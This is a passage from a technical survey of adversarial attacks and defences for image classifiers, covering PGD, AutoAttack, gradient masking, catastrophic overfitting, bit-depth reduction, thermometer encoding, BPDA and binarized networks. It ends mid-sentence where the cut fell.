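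Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their networks had usable gradients, but if rounding makes the gradient zero everywhere, PGD fails too because it never leaves its random starting point.

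### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts, so two papers can report different adversarial accuracies for the same network. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives this sensitivity, along with gradient masking, as the reason why Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. AutoAttack runs several attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

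- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss built from ratios of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this loss, so an overconfident network cannot make its gradient vanish.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
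- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradient.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), often found adversarial accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes using the two together as the standard. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) call RobustBench the most widely adopted framework but object that its entries differ in network design, training time and the use of generated training images. A higher rank may therefore come from a bigger network instead of a better defence.

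Researchers with little computing power often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops the boundary attack, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench to compare the attacks themselves. AttackBench limits every attack to the same number of forward and backward passes and scores it by how close it comes to the smallest adversarial change that any tested attack found.

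AutoAttack is not adapted to the defence it tests. Three of its four attacks use the gradient, so a network that rounds its activations can block all three unless the tester substitutes a straight-through estimator. Only Square Attack would still work, and it is a black-box attack, which is usually weaker.

### Label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on FGSM inputs greatly reduced its errors on such inputs. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way on ImageNet, the network classified FGSM images more accurately than ordinary ones, even though the attack is meant to cause errors. It classified 76.6% of ordinary images correctly, and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on epsilon.

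They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Its single step is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to recognise the pattern it leaves in the image. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the version made without it.

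Label leaking disappeared when training and testing used a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, which does not need the true label. Accuracy on attacked images then stayed between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the 77.3% on ordinary ones. The paper recommends against measuring robustness with FGSM and the true label, and suggests using the network's own most likely label instead. Leaking also occurred in the MNIST network from the original FGSM paper, but it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed it because the attack caused far more errors than that.

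Training on a one-step attack that does not use the true label did not make the network robust. A network trained on the least-likely-class attack kept about 74% accuracy against that attack at an epsilon of 8, but only 3.0% against the iterative version. A network with no adversarial training kept 1.8% against the iterative version.

### How FGSM training masks the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues explained this failure by pointing out that training on one-step attacks has two very different solutions. The network can become robust, so that no permitted input has a high loss. Or it can bend its loss near each training image until a single gradient no longer leads to the damaging inputs:

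$$L(h(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y)$$

Here $h$ is the trained network. Both solutions give a low training loss, and nothing in the objective favours the robust one.

On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained, it reached only 7%. The attack was weaker there because the gradient pointed in a less useful direction, even though its average length was greater, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

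Adding a random first step showed how much the plain one-step attack had missed. At an epsilon of 16, the plain attack gave the trained network an error rate of 26.6%. The random step raised this to 64.8%, even though the attack still used one gradient and had only half of epsilon left for the gradient step. A two-step iterative attack starting from the original image reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step near that image. A transfer attack using one-step images made on another network, Inception v4, gave an error rate of 36.3%, about ten points higher than images made with the trained network's own gradient.

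Training on R+FGSM can leave a network vulnerable to attacks with more steps. On MNIST, a network trained this way kept more than 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding adversarial images made on other networks with fixed weights to the training data, because changes to the network during training cannot weaken attacks that do not use its gradient. For the classifier Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the error rate under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. White-box attacks with several steps or a random start still succeeded about as often as before.

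Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 in an appendix to their paper on quantization. They trained one full-precision network on FGSM inputs and another on R+FGSM inputs, then attacked both with FGSM at an epsilon of 8. For the transfer attack, they used a separately trained VGG-16 as the substitute.

| Training | Unaltered images | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
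| FGSM | 94.55% | 94.18% | 51.65% |
| R+FGSM | 91.61% | 51.65% | 87.39% |

White-box FGSM barely affected the FGSM-trained network, while images made without access to its weights fooled it about half the time. The white-box attack did more damage than the transfer attack to the R+FGSM-trained network, as expected. However, the figure 51.65% appears twice, in different rows and columns. Another table in the paper gives 52% for the R+FGSM-trained network under white-box FGSM, which supports that entry. The paper contains no second measurement of the FGSM-trained network under transfer, so the 51.65% there may be a copying error. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown on ImageNet that FGSM training masks gradients, so that finding doesn't depend on this figure.

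### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also work for a while and then fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded it in a run on CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have made the failure look like an improvement.

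Wong and colleagues had proposed a random start as the remedy. Unlike R+FGSM, their version draws each pixel's starting change from anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, then takes a full-sized step and clips the result back into range. In their comparison on MNIST, changing the starting point helped most. They attributed this to random starts giving the network more varied inputs to learn from.

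Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by training with PGD but pushing every pixel of the result to the full plus or minus epsilon, as FGSM does. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was unnecessary. They proposed that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. FGSM training without a random start, but with the step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255, gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start prevented the collapse up to an epsilon of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

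Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalises a network if its gradient changes direction within the permitted range. It uses the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(x, y),\ \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

A value of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, so one step is a good attack. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting the gradient a short distance away.

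Many other remedies followed. N-FGSM starts from larger random noise, some methods reuse perturbations from earlier in training, and others adapt the step size for each image. ELLE pushes the network to be locally linear, and LIET removes label information during training. Pan and Yao re-implemented more than 20 methods with the same network and settings. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, later added one that resets the weights. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

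| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 1.95 |
| FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 0.55 |
| FGSM with random start | 48.27% | 43.09% | 0.53 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 0.54 |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 1.56 |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46% | 0.82 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 0.72 |
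| Weight reset | 54.63% | 50.45% | 1.05 |

Plain FGSM does not show 0% here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD during training, usually one from before the collapse. The best fast methods nearly match PGD training in half the time or less. Accuracy under AutoAttack is almost 15 points lower than under PGD for ELLE, compared with about 4 to 6 points lower for the other methods. ELLE's AutoAttack results also had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so at least one run had probably collapsed in a way that PGD did not fully detect.

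Pan measured the collapse every few batches. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss did almost nothing to reverse the collapse. The remedy is to check accuracy under PGD after every pass through the data and replace the weights with their running average if that accuracy has dropped by more than 8 points.

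None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, but Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights, so Pan combines the reset with extra penalties that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images similar.

Researchers disagree on the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Here the trigger would be the FGSM perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues had said something similar about label leaking ten years earlier.

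### Five warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of them completely and one partially, and drew up a list of test results that should make a reader suspicious:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can search more thoroughly, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
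2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and should do at least as well. The FGSM-trained network of Lin and colleagues fails this check.
3. Attacks with no limit on epsilon succeed less than 100% of the time. An attacker who can change the image completely can always produce something the network gets wrong.
4. Random search finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none. If 100,000 random samples within epsilon include one that fools the network, a working gradient should have led to it or to another.
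5. A larger epsilon does not increase the success rate. Every change permitted at a small epsilon is still permitted at a larger one.

The last of these checks can give a false alarm if the only attack is FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues tested an undefended Inception v3 with the one-step attack that targets the least likely class, and its accuracy rose from 27.2% at an epsilon of 8 to 29.5% at 16. With a larger limit, a one-step attack can overshoot inputs that would have fooled the network. The check makes sense for PGD, which can stop anywhere within the limit.

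Athalye and colleagues warn that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Several of the checks compare two attacks, so they cannot detect masking if both attacks fail, and transfer attacks and random search often fail even on undefended networks. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that FGSM training with a random start often produced networks with masked gradients and no robustness to gradient-free attacks. Pan describes a network that still did well against ten-step PGD on the validation images after its robustness on the test images had collapsed.

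A tester therefore also needs an adaptive attack built for the particular defence, such as the repaired version of FGSM for binarized networks. PGD training passed all five checks, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the level its developers had claimed. But researchers' confidence in it rests on other evidence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that formal verification has confirmed the robustness of small networks trained this way, and that attackers failed to break larger ones in public challenges.

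## Rounding the input: bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few values before the image enters the network. It takes almost no computation and can protect a network that someone else has already trained. As in the earlier 2-bit example, it erases a small change only in pixels that start far enough from a rounding threshold, and the number of such pixels depends on the images.

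### When rounding erases a change

Reducing an image to 1 bit per pixel rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing* that a change of 0.30 in either direction doesn't alter the rounded value of a pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80. Nearly all the pixels of an MNIST digit lie in those two ranges, so FGSM with an epsilon of 0.3 can flip only the few grey pixels, mostly along the edges of the pen strokes.

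Photographs contain pixels of every brightness. With 4 bits, the permitted values are 1/15 (about 0.067) apart. If the pixel values are spread evenly, a perturbation with an epsilon of 8/255 pushes about 47% of them across a threshold, and each one that crosses moves by 0.067, more than twice the change the attacker made. With 5 bits, the same perturbation pushes about 97% of the pixels across a threshold.

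The pixels that cross a threshold all move in the direction the attacker chose, so their effects add up. The linear classifier from the earlier worked example had 784 weights of +0.02 or -0.02, and FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 shifted its logit by 1.568. Suppose a 1-bit filter rounds the pixels before they are classified, and their original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One pixel in ten crosses the threshold, but each changes by 1 instead of 0.1. The average shift is 78.4 × 0.02 = 1.568, the same as without the filter. If every pixel starts below 0.4 or above 0.6, none crosses and the shift is zero.

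An attacker who can choose the whole image can exploit the filter. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but the filter converts it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore do not recommend rounding as a defence on its own, and use it as one part of a detector.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* introduces feature squeezing, which simplifies an input so that an attacker has fewer ways to alter it. The paper tests bit-depth reduction and two kinds of smoothing, one of which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It reduces an image to $i$ bits by uniform quantization with a step of $1/(2^i - 1)$ and no offset.

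They first attacked undefended networks, using 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, and then rounded the adversarial images. These are their results for FGSM:

| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Rounding | FGSM images, accuracy before and after rounding | Ordinary images, accuracy before and after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.302 | 1 bit | 54%, 92% | 99.43%, 99.33% |
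| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 5 bits | 15%, 17% | 94.84%, 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 4 bits | 15%, 21% | 94.84%, 93.11% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 4 bits | 1%, 5% | 69.70%, 68.00% |

Against FGSM, rounding helped a great deal on MNIST but hardly at all on photographs, although the perturbations to the photographs were far smaller. Rounding worked better against one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a chosen label. On CIFAR-10 images altered by that attack, rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy from 0% to 84%. Xu and colleagues suspect that rounding works less well against FGSM because FGSM makes larger changes. Its perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average Euclidean length of 0.863, compared with 0.358 for the Carlini and Wagner attack when it targeted the least likely class.

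The detector runs the network on both the original image and a squeezed version, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The score lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a network gives a CIFAR-10 image a 90% probability of being a ship and 10% of being an aeroplane, but gives the squeezed version 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector rejects the image. Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for calibration would exceed it. When a detector combines several squeezers, it uses the highest score.

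Their best combinations caught 98.2% of the successful adversarial images on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, averaged over all the attacks. For FGSM alone, the rates were 100%, 20.8% and 43.4%. Rounding contributed little to the CIFAR-10 rate for FGSM. A detector using only 5-bit rounding caught none of the successful FGSM images on that dataset, while one using only a median filter caught 18.8%.

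### Attacks on the detector

The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks that assume the attacker knows about it. They searched for the misclassified image closest to the original in Euclidean distance. Since rounding has a derivative of zero, they computed the gradient on the network without rounding, and after each search step they checked whether the rounded image also fooled the network. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

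The attack succeeded on every image against both 1-bit rounding on MNIST and 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, but it had to change the images about three or four times as much as it did without rounding. The average distance rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, rounding to 3 or more bits made almost no difference to the distance.

He and colleagues attacked a detector that combined rounding with a median filter. They added the gradient from a second copy of the network, which received the smoothed image, and again left rounding out of the gradient. They accepted only images whose score stayed below the detector's threshold. The attack succeeded on every image from both datasets. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was 0.601, compared with 0.945 for rounding alone. Images that pass the combined detector also fool the network after rounding, so the attack on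 rounding alone had evidently missed closer adversarial images.

Xu and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack on their own network, with a detection threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076, and it succeeded on 68% of images. They objected that the attack did not limit epsilon. The largest pixel change in a successful image averaged 0.79, and many of the images looked obviously wrong. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This was a weak test if they clipped the changes after the search had finished, as their description suggests, because an attack limited to 0.3 from the start would have searched for different changes.

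Choosing the filter's cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised the rate to 46.5%.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, kept the standard attacks but allowed them larger changes. They ran FGSM in ten small steps and raised epsilon until the detector failed. On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded when the largest pixel change averaged 0.070, about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale, and they judged the images to have minimal visible distortion. That change is more than twice the usual limit of 8, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work within that limit. On MNIST, complete success required an average of 0.900, which visibly damaged the digits.

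The MNIST results are consistent with how rounding works. An epsilon of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above 0.5, so the 1-bit filter removes most of the perturbation. But neither Xu and colleagues nor He and colleagues report an attack that accounts for the filter and never exceeds 0.3, so the 1% is not a reliable upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

### QuSecNets

Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, put the rounding into an extra layer at the front of the network. The layer approximates a staircase with $n$ levels by averaging $n-1$ sigmoid curves:

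$$y = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(x - t_k)}}$$

Each $t_k$ is a threshold, and $z$ sets how steep the curves are. In the constant version the thresholds are evenly spaced and $z$ is 50. In the trainable version $z$ is 5 and the network learns the thresholds by backpropagation, which is possible because the curves are differentiable.

With $z$ at 5, the layer barely rounds. If it has one threshold, at 0.5, it maps a black pixel to 0.08 and a white one to 0.92. When an attacker raises a grey pixel from 0.45 to 0.55, the layer's output rises from 0.44 to 0.56. With $z$ at 50, the same change raises the output from 0.08 to 0.92, so the constant version is much closer to true rounding.

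Under white-box FGSM on MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.3, the constant version raised accuracy from 1.48% to 97.51%. Xu and colleagues' 1-bit filter also produced a large gain, probably for the same reason. The steep curves may also hide some of the gradient. With one threshold at 0.5, their slope at a white pixel is less than a billionth, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.1, the defence did not do well against white-box FGSM, which Khalid and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of those images to rounding errors. They also found that accuracy under FGSM fell as they increased the number of levels from 2 to 6, because closer thresholds let more of the perturbation through.

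The defended networks kept 88% accuracy on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10 against a white-box Carlini and Wagner attack limited to an epsilon of 0.1, compared with 0% for undefended networks. Accuracy dropped sharply at an epsilon of 0.2. Khalid and colleagues ran this attack for 100 iterations and used only ten source images for its targeted version, whereas Sharma and Chen ran the same kind of attack for 1,000 iterations at each of nine settings. The evaluation of QuSecNets included neither PGD nor an attack designed for the defence, so the 54% may reflect the short attack as much as the robustness of the network.

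### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 to make networks less linear. It turns each pixel value $x$ into $l$ bits, and the bit in position $k$ is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With 10 levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, because the value exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6. The number of ones rises with the pixel's brightness, like the liquid in a thermometer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it becomes 30,720 bits.

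Ordinary rounding would turn 0.66 into one number, which the first layer would multiply by a single weight. With thermometer encoding, each bit has its own weight, so the network can respond strongly when a pixel passes 0.3 and not at all when it passes 0.4. As in bit-depth reduction, a perturbation changes the code only if it moves the pixel across a threshold. Adding 0.031 to a pixel of 0.66 leaves its code unchanged, but adding it to a pixel of 0.68 gives 0.711 and flips the seventh bit.

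Like rounding, the encoding blocks the gradient, so Buckman and colleagues tested their defence with their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the encoded inputs. It assigns an adjustable score to each level a pixel could take, follows the gradient with respect to those scores, and then picks a single level for each pixel. On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy under this attack. When they also trained the network on inputs produced by seven steps of LS-PGA, accuracy rose to 80%.

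One of their own results should have raised doubts about the 80%. When they made adversarial images on an adversarially trained network without the encoding and tried them on the defended network, the defended network's accuracy fell to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence of a masked gradient.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a generalisation of the straight-through estimator. The attacker chooses a smooth function whose output resembles that of the non-differentiable step, and then proceeds as follows:

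1. Run the defended network on the current image, using the real encoding or rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate the loss. At the non-differentiable step, use the derivative of the smooth stand-in.
3. Take one PGD step with the resulting gradient.
4. Repeat. The attack often needs more iterations than usual because each gradient is slightly wrong.
5. Test the final image on the real defended network.

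The forward calculation has to use the real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward calculations against thermometer encoding, the attack was many times less effective, probably because the stand-in produces fractional values and the network was trained only on zeros and ones.

For thermometer encoding, the stand-in is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\right)$$

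A pixel of 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers the real code, 1111110000. The original paper specifies rounding down, but that would turn every entry into 0. The derivative is 1 for each of the first six entries and 0 for the rest, so the gradient for the pixel is the sum of the gradients for the bits that are 1.

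Suppose a pixel is at 0.68 and the gradients for its six active bits add up to 0.9. The attack raises the pixel. When it passes 0.7, the seventh bit becomes 1 and its gradient is added to the sum. If that gradient is -1.5 and the others have not changed, the total is now -0.6, so the attack lowers the pixel again. BPDA therefore includes the gradient for a threshold above the pixel only after the pixel crosses it. A single FGSM step with the same stand-in could not correct the mistake.

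### Results on CIFAR-10

BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network with thermometer encoding alone to 1% at an epsilon of 0.015. At 0.031, the limit Buckman and colleagues had used, accuracy was 0%. Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over a standard network without the encoding. At 0.031 the full comparison is:

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
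|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training with PGD, no encoding | not applicable | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy under LS-PGA before attacking the adversarially trained version, so the difference is due to the attack. The remaining 30% comes from adversarial training, and it is 17 points lower than the same training achieves without the encoding. They attribute this gap to training on inputs from a comparatively weak attack, which did not teach the network to withstand a stronger one. The encoding did not remove the adversarial inputs, and it made training less effective because it hid the gradient from the defenders too.

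Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that these results appeared soon after the conference accepted the defence. The software library *DeepRobust* (2020) now includes thermometer encoding among its gradient-masking defences.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* by Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) describes a different kind of attack that also works without a stand-in. The attacker can send images to the network and read its logits, but does not know that the network has a defence. The attacker trains a substitute network, as in the attack by Papernot and colleagues, but uses logits instead of labels and trains on copies of the images with random noise of various strengths. The substitute learns from these copies how the defended network's logits change around each image. Logits are more useful for this than probabilities, because limited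 numerical precision can hide the effect of slight noise on probabilities. Hashemi and colleagues report that small perturbations made with the substitute fooled networks with thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10.

### The identity as a stand-in for bit-depth reduction

For bit-depth reduction, the stand-in is the identity, as in the straight-through estimator. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ is the network behind it, the approximate gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is

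$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker rounds the image, computes the network's ordinary gradient at the rounded image, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded image.

Athalye and colleagues attacked five defences that Guo, Rana and colleagues had proposed for ImageNet in 2018. Each defence transforms the image before classification, and the five include bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, the attack replaced the transformation with the identity in the backward pass. For the randomised transformations, it also averaged gradients over many random draws.

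Athalye and colleagues report bypassing all five defences. Even against the strongest, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the network assign every image a randomly chosen label. They limited the root-mean-square change to each image to 0.05, about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, so some pixels could change by more. They give no separate accuracy for bit-depth reduction. Guo and colleagues had credited their defences' success largely to random choices hidden from the attacker, but bit-depth reduction makes none, so the identity stand-in was enough to attack it.

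## Binarized networks: the robustness claim and the repaired attack

Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization, with each weight restricted to -1 or +1. A weight then needs 1 bit instead of 32, and a chip can replace most multiplications with simple bit operations. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) published what they believed was the first formal study of such networks under attack. They hoped these networks would be robust for two reasons. First, if networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, a network with many discontinuities should be safer. Second, binarized networks are hard to train, and they suspected that the same difficulty would hinder an attack that follows the gradient for many steps, but this amounts to predicting gradient masking.

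### FGSM and transfer attacks on MNIST

They tested three versions of a small convolutional network on MNIST. The first is a full-precision network. The second rounds the weights and activations of its hidden layers to -1 and +1 and keeps the first layer at full precision. The third is also binarized but has a learned scale, a small multiplier (such as 0.01) that shrinks the large values binarization produces. All three always give the same output for the same image. (Galloway and colleagues also tried rounding weights at random, which is a separate defence.)

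For the white-box attack, they ran FGSM and passed the gradient through the rounding steps with the straight-through estimator. For the transfer attack, they followed the method of Papernot and colleagues. They trained a two-layer full-precision substitute, starting from 150 images labelled by the target, and ran FGSM on the substitute. These are the averages over four training runs for the largest networks, which had 256 filters in the first layer:

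| Network | Error on ordinary digits | Accuracy, white-box FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | Accuracy, white-box FGSM, epsilon 0.3 | Accuracy, transferred FGSM, epsilon 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.06% | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 2.3% | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized with learned scale | 1.2% | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binarized network looks by far the most robust of the three under white-box FGSM, but it is the least robust under the transfer attack. A white-box attacker can also use the transferred images, so the network's true adversarial accuracy at 0.3 is at most about 39%, half the accuracy measured under white-box FGSM. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern, in which a black-box attack beats a white-box one, as a sign of masked gradients. On the other two networks, the white-box attack does much more damage than the transfer attack, as is normal.

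A second clue is that the network with a learned scale had almost the same accuracy under white-box FGSM as the full-precision network, even though its hidden weights are just as binary as the plain binarized network's. If binary values removed adversarial inputs, the scaled network should have kept much of the protection. It was also more accurate than the plain binarized network under the transfer attack, which suggests that the scale made the gradient more useful to the attacker without weakening the network.

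Adversarial training on FGSM inputs should help against FGSM, but it lowered the plain binarized network's accuracy at 0.3 from 78% to 58%. Galloway and colleagues added these inputs only in the last five passes through the data, and they suspect that the weights had nearly stopped changing by then. The drop could also mean that the extra training made the gradient less misleading.

Galloway and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack. After 100 iterations, it had reduced the accuracy of almost every full-precision network to zero, while the largest plain binarized network still had 22% accuracy. The plain binarized network they tested for 1,000 iterations still had 19%. They present this as an advantage of binarization. But this attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the input, so the remaining 19% is another warning sign of masking.

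The paper's claims are more cautious than its best figures. The abstract reports better robustness against some attacks and, at worst, parity with full precision, while the conclusion states that there was no substantial improvement against single-step attacks. For networks without adversarial training, the MNIST transfer results do not support even the claim of parity, since the binarized networks had 39% and 54% accuracy, well below the 73% for full precision. The largest scaled binarized network did reach parity when trained on PGD inputs. Its accuracy was 85.6% under white-box FGSM at 0.3, compared with 85% for full precision, and 96.4% under the transfer attack, compared with 96.7%. With only 64 filters, the binarized network fell behind under white-box FGSM, with 67% compared with 80.2%.

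### Oversized logits

Galloway and colleagues identified the likely cause themselves. They found that the logits of a plain binarized network with 64 filters were about four times as large as those of the scaled and full-precision networks. Suppose an output unit adds up 1,024 inputs of -1 or +1, each multiplied by a weight of -1 or +1. Even if the signs are unrelated, the total has a typical size of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. With ordinary weights of about 0.03, the typical size would be about 1. The learned scale shrinks the values again, which is consistent with the apparent robustness disappearing in the third network.

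They compared this to defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also inflates logits. It uses softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the total. A constant called the temperature, $T$, divides the logits first:

$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature 100. Because softmax divides the logits by the temperature, the second network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to make confident predictions. The defender then runs it at temperature 1, which leaves the logits at their full size, so softmax returns probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1.

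Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the inflation on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner changed an existing attack to use the gradient of the probabilities and divided the logits by $T$ before applying softmax. The original attack had succeeded on 0.45% of images. The altered version produced the chosen label on 96.4%, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, so distillation added no protection.

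It was less clear whether the same repair would work for FGSM. In their longer paper on attacks, Carlini and Wagner report that dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM succeed against distilled networks, and that they could not explain why. The targeted variant they used may have been too weak, since even against an undefended network it reached a typical target label on only 42% of MNIST digits. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler and older attacks than Carlini and Wagner's can also bypass distillation.

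Galloway and colleagues also suspected a second kind of masking. They trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs and binarized one hidden layer. The networks learned reasonable boundaries, but their gradients had sharp edges and peaks, and doubling the number of hidden units left almost no useful gradient. Rescaling the logits would not smooth out these edges and peaks. They dealt with the oversized logits by training new networks with a learned scale, so they did not establish whether an attacker could break an already trained binarized network by rescaling its logits.

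### How a saturated softmax removes the gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, developed that attack. They start by splitting the gradient of the loss with respect to the input into two factors:

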